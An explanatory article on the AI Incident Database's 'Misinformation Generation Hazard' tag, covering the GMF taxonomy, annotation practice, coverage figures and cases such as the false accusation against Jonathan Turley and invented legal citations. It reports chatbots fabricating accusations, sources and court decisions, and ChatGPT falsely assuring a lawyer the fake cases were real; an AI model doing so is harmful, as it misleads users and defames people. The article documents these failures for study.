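# The "Misinformation Generation Hazard" label in the AI Incident Database

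## What the label means and where it comes from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is an archive of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and research, opened it to the public in November 2020. Another non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now maintains it. Annotators can apply the label "Misinformation Generation Hazard" to cases involving systems that generate false content and present it as fact. The label belongs to the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, a scheme for recording what probably went wrong technically.

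### What counts as an incident

The archive contains reports and incidents. A report is a source document, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure. An incident is the event that one or more reports describe, and an editor gives it a number and a short summary. In March 2026 the archive held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to a count cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Members of the public send in many of the reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted 96 named submitters and about 1,200 source websites. The project was partly inspired by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, a shared register of known software flaws, and aims to make repeats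 of past failures less likely.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The event is "alleged" because editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether every claim is true. To decide whether the AI system played a part, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without it. Harm can be physical, but it can also be a damaged reputation, a financial loss or a disrupted court case.

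A case counts as near harm only if something outside the system interrupted a chain of events that was leading to harm. For example, a bank employee might stop a customer from wiring money to a scammer who is using a cloned voice. If a source describes a danger but no event has happened yet, the database files the report as an "issue".

### The GMF taxonomy

A standard incident record shows who built the system, who used it and who was harmed, but seldom why the system failed. In aviation, mandatory reporting produces findings about causes. AI had no comparable regime when Pittaras and McGregor began work on GMF, so they proposed that experts infer the likely causes from public reports. They described the scheme in a November 2022 preprint, *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022). A workshop paper with the same title followed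 at SafeAI, a meeting in Washington on 13 and 14 February 2023. Pittaras and McGregor both listed the Responsible AI Collaborative as their affiliation.

GMF consists of three lists of tags. The first covers goals, meaning what someone deployed the system to do. The second covers methods and technologies, meaning how its makers built it. The third covers technical failure causes and includes "Misinformation Generation Hazard".

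The paper's worked example is AIID incident 72, in which a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, the site's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The goal tag is "Translation", which is clear from the news story. One of the method tags is "Neural Network", because a report mentioned Facebook's move to neural machine translation. The failure tags are "Distributional Bias" (a skew in the data that the system learned from) and "Limited Training Data". Both are based on a passage in the reports about the many dialects of Arabic, which make the language hard for translation software.

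Pittaras and McGregor expected annotators to know the goal nearly always and the method in many cases, but to usually need expert judgement to identify the failure cause. Annotators therefore mark each tag as "known" or "potential" and attach a passage from a report to justify it.

GMF started without a fixed set of tags. An annotator who meets a failure that no existing tag fits can write a new one, and the hope was that the lists of tags would come to reflect a consensus among safety researchers. The tags are not grouped into a hierarchy, though the design leaves room for one. Tags are meant to be general ("Clustering" rather than "K-Means Clustering"), each with a name of about one to three words and a description of up to about 30 words that gives annotators its exact meaning.

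An open, flat list can include different kinds of tags. "Concept Drift", another failure tag, refers to a mechanism in which the world changes after training and the patterns a model learned stop holding. "Misinformation Generation Hazard" describes a system's output without specifying the mechanism. If skewed training data caused a system to produce falsehoods, an annotator could reasonably tag both the cause and the output. In incident 72, the software gave a false account of what the man had written, but the example's failure tags cover only the suspected causes.

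### GMF and the CSET taxonomy

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University made an earlier, separate taxonomy for the same database. McGregor announced it in July 2021 in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* and explained that the database would host more than one taxonomy because reasonable people can have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently. CSET later released a second edition, the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, list GMF separately from both editions.

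The two schemes record different information. CSET's annotators record what harm occurred and to whom. They separate tangible harm, such as an injury or a loss of money, from intangible harm, such as psychological suffering, and actual harm from potential harm. In discussing earlier work, Pittaras and McGregor describe the first edition of CSET's taxonomy as rich but aimed more at real-world impact than at technical causes. CSET applied its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and has since stopped annotating.

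CSET and GMF are easy to confuse because McGregor is credited on both CSET's first edition and GMF. Two translated pages in the AI Incident Database, the Japanese version of *CSETv0* and the French version of *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, also describe GMF under a CSET heading. Anyone relying on those pages would credit GMF to the wrong organisation. The database's English *GMF* page names Pittaras as maintainer and McGregor as contributor.

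### A label without a public description

The same page defines the fields that hold the tags. "Known AI Technical Failure", for instance, is the field for a failure that "almost certainly contributes to the AI system failure" in the incident. The page lists "Misinformation Generation Hazard" with a count of incidents but no description. The taxonomy's design calls for a description, so one may exist in the underlying data.

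The database's operators leave such matters to the people who supply the taxonomies, who are responsible for their own schemes according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*. The operators had become more demanding by 2025, when GMF was more than two years old. In the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), they ask that definitions in new taxonomies be clear enough to resolve disputes over classification.

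The label's meaning therefore has to be inferred from its name, the field it appears in and how annotators use it. Together these suggest that an AI system generated false content presented as fact, and that its tendency to do so contributed to the harm or near harm in the incident. An annotator with the intended 30-word description might apply the label differently.

On this reading, the label records a cause. Editors record the damage that false content does separately, among the harmed parties and interests. They can enter "Epistemic integrity" there when an incident makes it materially harder for some audience or institution to know what is true. Atherton and McGregor warn against automatically adding a related entry, "Information integrity", whenever misinformation appears.

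### The three words of the name

Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent behind it. It includes disinformation, which is spread in order to deceive. The wider term suits a list of technical failures because a language model can generate a fictitious court case without anyone intending to mislead.

Taken literally, the wider term also covers deliberate fakes, but the label fits GMF less well in those cases. A program that produces a convincing fake video of a politician has done what its user wanted, so there may be no technical failure to record. Paeth and colleagues raise this problem, using deepfakes in Turkey's 2023 presidential election as their example, and conclude that annotators need not apply GMF to such incidents. Atherton and McGregor similarly distinguish misuse from failure. Their example of a failure is a legal drafting tool that fabricates an authority, which then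 goes into a court filing. The label most clearly fits falsehoods of this second kind, which the user did not ask for.

The word "Generation" ties the label to systems that make the false content. In AIID incident 348, YouTube's recommendation algorithm allegedly showed videos about election fraud disproportionately to users who already doubted that the election was legitimate. Going by its wording, the label does not cover that case, because people made the videos. The machine-assigned MIT risk classification, which the AI Incident Database also displays, has a broader category for systems that "inadvertently generate or spread" incorrect information.

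The AI Vulnerability Database, a separate collection of weaknesses in AI systems, has a category called "Generative Misinformation". Krawczyk and colleagues show in their review that its taxonomy puts this category under ethics, next to bias and toxicity, and keeps accuracy under performance. GMF, by contrast, classifies the production of falsehoods as a technical failure in its own right.

The word "hazard" in the label is puzzling. In product safety it ordinarily means a source of possible harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs its own monitor of AI incidents, similarly calls a potential harm a hazard and an event that has caused harm an incident. In a case from July 2026, people in China had used AI tools to create and spread false reports of floods, which misled the public during an emergency. The machine-written assessment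 in the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China* (2026) classed the event as an "AI Incident" because harm had occurred.

The AIID's editors use "hazard" in much the same way. In their guide, they tell submitters to choose "issue" for a hazard with no qualifying event, and Paeth and colleagues announced a plan to align the database's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards". Yet annotators apply "Misinformation Generation Hazard" to incidents, where by definition someone has already alleged harm or near harm. A researcher who searched for "hazard" to find risks that had not yet materialised would get the wrong records.

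The wording makes more sense if the hazard belongs to the system and the incident is one occasion when it did damage. A chatbot that has falsely accused one person of a crime can do the same to another, so the danger remains after the incident. This reading fits one use of GMF. In 2024 the taxonomy powered Risk Checklists, a tool on the AIID site. Users could enter a system's possible goals, methods and failures and retrieve past incidents that illustrated its risks. For someone planning a new chatbot, false output is a hazard in the ordinary sense. However, the field definition does not settle whether this reading is correct, and the word may have been chosen less carefully than the reading implies.

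The label overlaps heavily with the more familiar term "hallucination," which means a language model's output of false or invented content presented as fact. The label covers more kinds of system, because its name doesn't limit it to language models or text. It also covers far fewer outputs, because a falsehood must be part of an incident to count. Atherton and McGregor usually treat a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on as an issue or a product error. The same goes for an invented citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft, but it becomes an incident if the lawyer files it with a court.

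That threshold excludes nearly all the false statements that language models produce. A popular model has millions of users a month, and Paeth and colleagues note that even a small probability of hallucination can then affect thousands of people. A falsehood can get the label only if it caused harm or nearly did, and someone then described it publicly.

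## How annotators assign the label and how often

An incident involving a falsehood gets the label only if an annotator reads the reports and decides that "Misinformation Generation Hazard" describes a technical failure behind the harm. The annotator also records how certain that is. In September 2024 GMF covered about a quarter of the database, so the number of incidents with the label depends partly on which ones annotators have reviewed.

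### From the goal to the failure cause

In Pittaras and McGregor's six-step workflow, annotators start with the goal, which is the easiest thing to establish, and use each answer to narrow down the next. Incident 72, the Facebook mistranslation, shows how the steps fit together.

1. The annotator tags the system's goal from the reports alone. For incident 72 this is "Translation".
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The example retrieves two: gender bias in Google Translate (incident 59) and a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur (incident 216).
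3. The annotator gathers what specialists know about such systems. For translation, this includes the usual model designs and the problems with languages for which little training data exists.
4. The annotator infers the methods. The example's tags are "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning" (roughly, learning what words mean from the contexts in which they appear).
5. The annotator widens the search to earlier incidents involving the same methods.
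6. The annotator infers the failure causes from everything gathered so far, including the failure tags on the earlier incidents. The example ends with "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".

The last step involves a lot of guesswork, because the passage about Arabic dialects is about translation software in general and doesn't establish that a shortage of data caused this mistake.

The last step should be easier when a chatbot invents a court case, because the reports describe the false output directly. An annotator who finds "Misinformation Generation Hazard" on several similar incidents also has a reason to use it again. That should make tagging more consistent, but it could spread an early mistake.

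### Certainty and evidence

Annotators mark a tag "known" or "potential" (meaning that it probably applies), attach a snippet, and explain in writing why the tag and the mark fit. Pittaras and McGregor consider these comments especially important for tags that required expertise or research, since those tend to be the least certain. The comments may be optional in practice, because the AI Incident Database's GMF page defines the field as a justification to add "if needed".

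Paeth and colleagues point out that editors and experts can later upgrade a "potential" tag or downgrade a "known" one, and can check the snippets and comments when they do.

A visitor to the website can't always tell whether an incident has the label. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 470* page, about a Bing chatbot that cited disinformation written by ChatGPT, lists GMF among the taxonomies applied to the incident but displays only the machine-assigned MIT classification.

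### The pilot

Pittaras and McGregor reported results for an initial batch of 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database at the time. The annotators were machine-learning and AI safety researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise. On average they gave each incident 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. They marked 48.68% of the tags as known and 51.32% as potential.

That even split probably overstates how much annotators knew about causes, because it includes the goals, which are nearly always clear. If every goal tag was "known", only about 39% of the method and failure tags were. The number of failure causes per incident is high because some systems did several tasks or combined several models, and some failures had more than one cause. An annotator could also tag both bias and opacity if a biased system was too opaque for anyone to diagnose the bias.

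Annotating an incident took 20 to 30 minutes if the annotator had to write new tags, and about 3 to 5 minutes if suitable tags already existed. Pittaras and McGregor expected the work to speed up as the lists of tags grew. They planned to annotate the whole database with help from volunteers and some automation.

### How much of the database GMF covers

According to Paeth and colleagues, 188 incidents had GMF tags by September 2024. The database then held more than 750 incidents, so the tagged share had risen from 12.4% in the pilot to about 25%.

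The AI Incident Database's GMF page, as it stood in July 2026, gives counts for the most common tags but no newer total. The database has grown a great deal, and in September 2026 its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, featured incident number 1697, though incident numbers are only a rough guide to the total. If annotators had added nothing since 2024, GMF would have covered about 14% of the 1,366 incidents that Krawczyk and colleagues cite for March 2026. The true share may be higher, but coverage is not close to complete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says of the database's several taxonomies that "none has been applied across the full database".

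Annotation time alone doesn't obviously explain the gap. At 3 to 5 minutes each, the other 1,178 incidents would have taken one person roughly 60 to 100 hours. That estimate assumes suitable tags already exist, but newer kinds of AI system may need new ones. At the slower pilot rate, the same work would take about 390 to 590 hours.

Some incidents without the label seem to fit it well. Incident 464 concerns ChatGPT's tendency to produce convincing references to works that don't exist, but the AI Incident Database lists only the MIT classification for it. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that an annotator considered and rejected it.

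### What the counts show

In July 2026 the label was the fifth most common "known" failure tag, with 36 incidents. The AI Incident Database's GMF page shows only the top five "potential" failure tags, and the label isn't among them. The fifth has 15 incidents, so the label can have at most 15 "potential" uses.

| Failure tag | Known | Potential | Share known (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | 24 | 74% |
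| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | 15 or fewer | 76% or more |
| Lack of Transparency | 42 | 15 or fewer | 74% or more |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | 25 | 61% |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | 15 or fewer | 71% or more |
| Limited Dataset | 36 or fewer | 26 | 58% or less |
| Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 36 or fewer | 20 | 64% or less |
| Underfitting | 36 or fewer | 15 | 71% or less |

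Annotators are mostly sure of the label when they use it, plausibly because a journalist can quote a false statement but usually can't inspect a model's training data. The tags for limited or incomplete data fit this explanation, since annotators mark them "potential" more often. "Generalization Failure" fits it less well. That tag means a system performs badly in situations unlike those in its training, which an outsider would have to infer, yet annotators mark about three quarters of its uses "known". Perhaps they considered a visible mistake in an unusual situation sufficient proof.

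A "known" mark also explains less for this label than for most. Knowing that a system had too little data gives a reason for its failure, but knowing that a chatbot produced a falsehood adds little to what the reports already described and doesn't explain why the chatbot did so.

Chatbots, the obvious source of such falsehoods, account for at most half of the label's "known" uses. Only 18 incidents have "Chatbot" as a known goal, and the page's short list of potential goals doesn't include it, so at least 18 of the 36 incidents must have another goal tag or none. The counts don't identify the systems in those incidents, but anyone can list the incidents with the taxonomy filter in the database's search tool. Some could involve text generators that annotators didn't regard as chatbots, and others could involve deliberate fakes, although those fit GMF's purpose poorly.

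The count of 36 does not measure how common AI falsehoods are. If the total is still 188, about 19% of GMF-tagged incidents have the label, but GMF-tagged incidents may not resemble the rest of the database. The most common known goals are "Autonomous Driving", with 37 incidents, and "Face Recognition", with 24.

In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 into themes. One group of 19 consists largely of fabricated citations and quotations and AI-assisted errors in legal filings, policy documents and journalism. That group, from only three months of additions, is more than half the size of the label's entire "known" count. Atherton warns that the groups partly reflect what editors chose to research, so they don't measure frequency either.

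### Missing facts and incidents outside GMF's scope

Some of GMF's uncertainty would remain even if annotators reached every incident. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that outsiders lack from facts that nobody can recover. A developer may know which model was running even if a journalist doesn't. But the developer may not have logged the system's output, or someone may have destroyed the logs. Language models are harder still to investigate because their output depends on the text users supply, and customers can adapt them or connect them to other software. To find out why a chatbot made a false accusation, an investigator might need the full conversation as well as the model.

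Long incidents are even harder to annotate. A developer may replace the model, change its approach or add safeguards while the harm continues, and each change can bring new methods and failure causes to tag, though the system's goal is less likely to change. A single "known" mark for the label could therefore cover several versions of a system that produced falsehoods for different reasons.

Other incidents, such as those involving deliberate deepfakes, fall outside GMF because no technical failure occurred. Paeth and colleagues put some harms to society as a whole in the same group, and in 2024 they were still discussing how to tell when a cause isn't technical. The difficulty comes from the database's broad scope, which includes intended harms, while GMF is designed to analyse failures. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,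 McGregor (2026) recalled that "failures" was rejected as a name for these events because it left out intended harms.

In Atherton's roundup, 76 of the 148 new incidents are in four groups that mostly involve misuse: scams, influence operations, synthetic sexual images and other misuse of synthetic media. If annotators left most of those untagged, GMF could be complete for that period with only about half of the incidents tagged. A fair coverage figure would divide the number of tagged incidents by the number of incidents that GMF suits, and nobody appears to have published that second number.

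### No published test of agreement

Nobody appears to have published a test of how often GMF annotators agree when they tag the same incidents separately. Pittaras and McGregor mention agreement as a standard that later versions of the data might have to meet before researchers rely on them. They also consider disagreement useful, because wide differences between annotators probably mean that the system is opaque and its failure is hard to diagnose.

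That makes sense for a hidden fault in training data. For "Misinformation Generation Hazard", annotators could just as easily disagree because the label has no public description. Two annotators could agree on exactly what a chatbot got wrong and still disagree about whether to tag the false output, its suspected cause or both. The "known" and "potential" marks record only how confident an annotator was, so they don't resolve this disagreement.

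Annotators are meant to consult earlier tags, and Pittaras and McGregor planned to show newcomers the choices of people with other kinds of expertise. This may improve the tags, but it would complicate a test of agreement between annotators, because agreement means less if one person has seen the other's answer.

Experience with the CSET taxonomy suggests that annotators will probably disagree in some cases. Paeth and colleagues report that its developers repeatedly revised their definitions, examples and procedures, which reduced but didn't eliminate variation between annotators. They attribute the remaining variation partly to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. GMF annotators can also write new tags, which gives them more ways to disagree.

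A small test would show how far the label's 36 "known" uses depend on who did the tagging. Two people would assign GMF tags independently, without seeing earlier ones. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that also had two experts read incident reports independently, so that researchers could compare eight language models with human reviewers. The AI Incident Database's 2025 policy doesn't require such a test, even for new taxonomies.

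## Reported cases of defamation, invented citations and other falsehoods

Three of the six incidents below have GMF tags, so they could have the "Misinformation Generation Hazard" label, but their pages don't show which tags they have. The other three have no GMF tags, so they don't have the label.

| Incident | What the system produced | Allegedly harmed | GMF listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 506 | An invented accusation of sexual harassment | Jonathan Turley | Yes |
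| 470 | An answer that used ChatGPT's disinformation as evidence | Microsoft and OpenAI | Yes |
| 642 | Gibberish | ChatGPT users | Yes |
| 464 | References to works that don't exist | ChatGPT users | No |
| 709 | False legal citations | A litigant, a court system and the public | No |
| 467 | A wrong claim about astronomy in an advertisement | Google and its shareholders | No |

### The false accusation against Jonathan Turley

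In March 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor in California, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools. He requested at least five examples, with quotes from newspaper articles. ChatGPT produced five, all with realistic details and sources, but Volokh found that three appeared to be false. Those three cited articles in The Washington Post, the Miami Herald and the Los Angeles Times that didn't exist.

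One of the three named Jonathan Turley, a law professor and media commentator. According to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023), the output placed Turley at Georgetown University and described a former student's complaint about his conduct on a law school trip to Alaska. It attributed a quotation to a Post article of 21 March 2018, but the newspaper found only a story from four days later, in which Turley talked about a former student. Turley said nobody had ever accused him of harassing a student. He teaches at George Washington University, not Georgetown, and has never taken students on a class trip, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment* points out.

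These reports leave little doubt that ChatGPT produced the false statements, but they provide much less evidence about the cause. Volokh's request for five examples may have contributed, because a system with fewer than five real examples could only complete the list by inventing some. The summary on the AI Incident Database page omits the number and describes only a request for a list of scholars who had harassed someone, so an annotator who read only the summary would miss this possible explanation.

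The version of the model can be hard to establish. Another report attached to the incident, Volokh's own article, describes ChatGPT inventing felony pleas. He had reached the system through a web page about ChatGPT-4 and first attributed the output to that model, then corrected this to ChatGPT-3.5.

The harm is also harder to establish than the falsehood. Volokh, the first person to see the accusation, was studying the chatbot's errors and checked its answer, so he didn't act on it. Turley called the experience "quite chilling" and pointed out that he had no journalist or editor to ask for a correction. OpenAI replied that it tells users ChatGPT may be inaccurate and that it was working on the problem.

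When Post reporters repeated Volokh's query the following week, the free version of ChatGPT declined to answer, but Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated the false claim. Its cited sources included Turley's own article about being falsely accused. This strengthens the case for harm, since someone researching Turley could have come across the claim in a search product, with sources listed underneath.

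A later report on the incident page, from 2024, covers people's names that caused ChatGPT to stop working. It describes content filters that OpenAI used partly to avoid legal trouble when the model invented harmful claims about people. Such filters can block a known falsehood without changing what made the model produce it, and they can also affect other people with the same name. The database's editors link Turley's case to a separate November 2024 incident about these filtering errors.

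### What courts have decided

Turley's case raised the question of how judges would treat a suit over a chatbot's output, which no court had answered. Jeff Kosseff, an expert on online speech, told the Post that "we just don't know." In the same week, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was threatening to sue OpenAI over false claims that he had served time in prison for bribery.

The first ruling came in a case brought by Mark Walters, an American radio host. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that said Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that Walters wasn't a party to the lawsuit and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. The court denied an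 early motion to dismiss his claim and considered it again after the two sides had exchanged evidence.

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first to allege that a chatbot had produced defamatory content. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent grounds for the decision: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages.

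The ground about the reader depended heavily on the circumstances. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) emphasises that OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT sometimes produces inaccurate information, and that Riehl admitted he hadn't believed the output. On the same reasoning, Turley would probably have struggled to sue over Volokh's query, because Volokh didn't believe the answer either. A claimant whose employer or customer had believed a false accusation would have a stronger case.

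Claimants did better in 2026, at least in the early stages. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over statements he says its AI tools made up about him. Google lost its bid to end the case on 24 July, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot's output, and they settled in August 2025.

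To win a defamation case, an American public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This test is awkward to apply when no employee wrote or read the statement before it appeared. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) examines what he calls a "sensational" theory in Starbuck's suit, which relies on chatbot output that allegedly incriminated Google. This evidence is weak because it comes from the system whose reliability is in dispute, and a chatbot that can invent a crime can also invent an account of what Google knew.

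James Keene has a more conventional way to prove fault in his suit against Google. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series "Black Bird" was based on his story. He alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries shown with search results, falsely described him as serving a life sentence, at one point for murdering three women. One summary cited Wikipedia for the claim, but Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim.

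In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that the false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) stresses that these allegations remain unproven. If Keene can prove that he warned Google, he can show that the company knew of the problem without relying on a chatbot's statements.

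A German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews because it considered the summaries Google's own words, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting the decision. The court's reasoning is also relevant in the US, where Section 230 protects online services from liability for content that other people created. Experts told the Post in 2023 that it was unclear whether this protection covers a company's own chatbot.

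European data protection law allows a different kind of claim because it requires personal data to be accurate, whether or not a reader believed it. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a Norwegian man. He had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it produced a false story in which he had murdered two of his children. The story included his real home town and the correct number of children. The group asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output, fix the model and pay a fine.

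Court cases can add facts that news reports lack, such as Riehl's admission. They are less likely to reveal why a model produced a falsehood, because a judge can often decide a case without knowing. The ruling in Walters's case depended on the reader, OpenAI's conduct and the damage, so an annotator could use it to support the label but would learn little about the data or design behind the error.

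The label also covers search features such as AI Overviews, not only chatbots. This matters because someone who searches for a name may see a false summary without starting a conversation with an AI system. That person may not have seen the warning that users accept when they sign up for ChatGPT.

### Invented citations

The fake newspaper article about Turley combined a defamatory claim with an invented source. Incident 464 concerns only invented sources. The database's entry, *ChatGPT Provided Non-Existent Citations and Links when Prompted by Users*, dates it to 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. In one of the four attached reports, a user of the forum Hacker News asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematical properties of lists and received convincing titles of works that didn't exist.

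The page identifies the victims only as "ChatGPT users". It describes a recurring behaviour more than a single event, and one of the attached reports is an article OpenAI published about earlier models before ChatGPT came out. Under the editors' current guide, the case might not qualify as an incident. The reports show that ChatGPT invented references for several people, but a handful of examples isn't enough to tell how often it did so.

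ChatGPT also invented work by Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California and Microsoft. A journalist who was using the chatbot to look for sources contacted her about an article it had recommended. The chatbot had supplied a title, a publication date and quotes, all of them fake. Crawford told the Post that she calls such inventions "hallucitations". In her case the error wasted some of the journalist's time, and it was discovered because the journalist contacted her.

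Invented citations do more damage in court, where opponents and judges have to look for each case. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit by an airline passenger who said that a metal serving cart had injured him in flight. His lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find. One of the passenger's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and had asked it whether the cases were real. Its answers falsely confirmed that they were.

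In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He did not object in principle to lawyers using AI, but he faulted these lawyers for failing to check the cases and for standing by them after the court questioned whether they existed. The harm therefore had at least two causes, and the label "Misinformation Generation Hazard" would describe only one of them, that ChatGPT generated false decisions. The other was that the lawyers failed in their professional duty to verify those decisions.

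People without lawyers face a similar risk and have fewer means of checking. In incident 709, a person representing themselves in a civil case in Manchester presented citations from ChatGPT. According to the AI Incident Database's *Unrepresented Litigant Misled by ChatGPT-Generated False Legal Citations in Manchester Court*, one case name was invented, and the other three cases were real but came with fictitious excerpts. Fictitious excerpts are harder to catch than an invented name, because a search for the name finds a real case and the reader has to compare the text. The judge decided the mistake was inadvertent and imposed no penalty. The database lists the litigant as both a user of the system and one of those it harmed.

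Sometimes the role of AI is in doubt. Incident 852 concerns an expert's affidavit in defence of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. The affidavit allegedly cited academic sources that don't exist, and the AI Incident Database's *Alleged Fake Citations Undermine Expert Testimony in Minnesota Deepfake Law Case* describes them as "potentially generated by ChatGPT". Failing to find a source is good evidence that the citation is false, but it doesn't show who or what invented it. An annotator would need the user's account or a record of the conversation to establish that.

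Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. By the end of 2025 it held several hundred decisions, most of them involving invented citations. That is many times the label's 36 "known" uses. The count is partial because the database includes only cases in which a court dealt with the problem in a decision. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge commented on them.

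### Gibberish, repetition and a costly advertisement

In incident 642, ChatGPT gave users nonsensical answers for several hours on 20 February 2024. An answer that makes no sense doesn't present anything false as fact, though one news headline used the phrase "wild hallucinations". Users were confused and some were worried, but nothing in the reports suggests that anyone came to believe something false. The AI Incident Database lists the incident as *ChatGPT Glitch Disrupts User Interactions with Nonsensical Outputs*, with the machine-assigned classification "Lack of capability or robustness". The cases of Turley and the invented references both got "False or misleading information".

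GMF annotators have also tagged incident 642. Under the interpretation used here, "Misinformation Generation Hazard" should not be among the tags, though an annotator who relied on the headline might have added it.

Unusually, OpenAI explained this failure, tracing it to a bug in the step where the model picks the numbers that stand for words. The bug led the model to string together words that made no sense. Annotators therefore have better evidence about the cause here than in Turley's case, although the label fits Turley's case much better.

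In Incident 470, a falsehood passed through two AI systems. A news article had discussed an example of COVID disinformation that ChatGPT was prompted to write as a demonstration. When TechCrunch reporters later queried Microsoft's Bing chatbot, it cited that example as evidence for the false claim.

A second report on the incident, The Verge's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023), describes how Bing's chatbot wrongly told users in March 2023 that Google had shut down the rival chatbot Bard. The report traces this claim to a news article about a false answer from Bard, and that answer to a joke in an online forum.

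The label could reasonably apply to Bing in both cases, because its chatbot wrote a new answer and presented the claim as true. It wouldn't cover a search engine that only linked to the article. Bing's error probably had a different cause from ChatGPT's in Turley's first case. ChatGPT apparently invented the Alaska trip, while Bing misread a real article as evidence for the claim. Better source checking might prevent Bing's error but not ChatGPT's. Using one tag for both would hide this difference unless annotators also tagged the cause.

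The database also lists Microsoft and OpenAI as the parties harmed in incident 470, presumably because the episode embarrassed them. The page does not mention any reader who believed the claim about COVID.

Incident 467, *Google's Bard Shared Factually Inaccurate Info in Promo Video*, involved a clearer financial loss, but the loss is less certainly linked to the falsehood. In February 2023 Google released a promotional video in which Bard gave a wrong answer about which telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Shares in Google's parent company fell by nearly 8% on the day the error became widely known, wiping about $100 billion off its value. Several of the AI Incident Database's 14 news reports on the incident attribute the fall to the mistake. Others also mention a company event that disappointed analysts, who had wanted more detail on how Google would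 compete with Microsoft. Investors were probably reacting to what the error suggested about Google's position in AI, since few are likely to have relied on the answer itself.

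## What other classifications and measurements show

Annotators have marked the label "known" on 36 incidents. Another AIID category for falsehoods, part of the machine-assigned MIT risk classification, contains about three times as many. That classification includes incidents without GMF tags, such as incident 464 on ChatGPT's invented references.

### The MIT category for false information

The MIT scheme sorts AI risks into seven domains and 23 subdomains. The subdomain closest to the label is 3.1, "False or misleading information", which covers AI systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information". Such information can give users false beliefs and undermine their autonomy. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database listed 109 incidents in the Misinformation domain, 105 of them in subdomain 3.1. The other four presumably belong to the domain's only other subdomain,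 which covers personalised falsehoods that erode people's shared understanding of reality.

The word "inadvertently" excludes deliberate deception, which has its own domain, "Malicious Actors & Misuse". If a chatbot invents a crime when someone asks about a professor, the incident belongs in 3.1, but a propagandist's use of the same chatbot to write false news belongs in 4.1, which covers disinformation campaigns and had 84 incidents. Scams that rely on fake identities belong in 4.3, which had 193. Together, 4.1 and 4.3 had more than two and a half times as many incidents as 3.1, but not all of those incidents involve false content, because 4.1 also covers surveillance and 4.3 also covers cheating in education.

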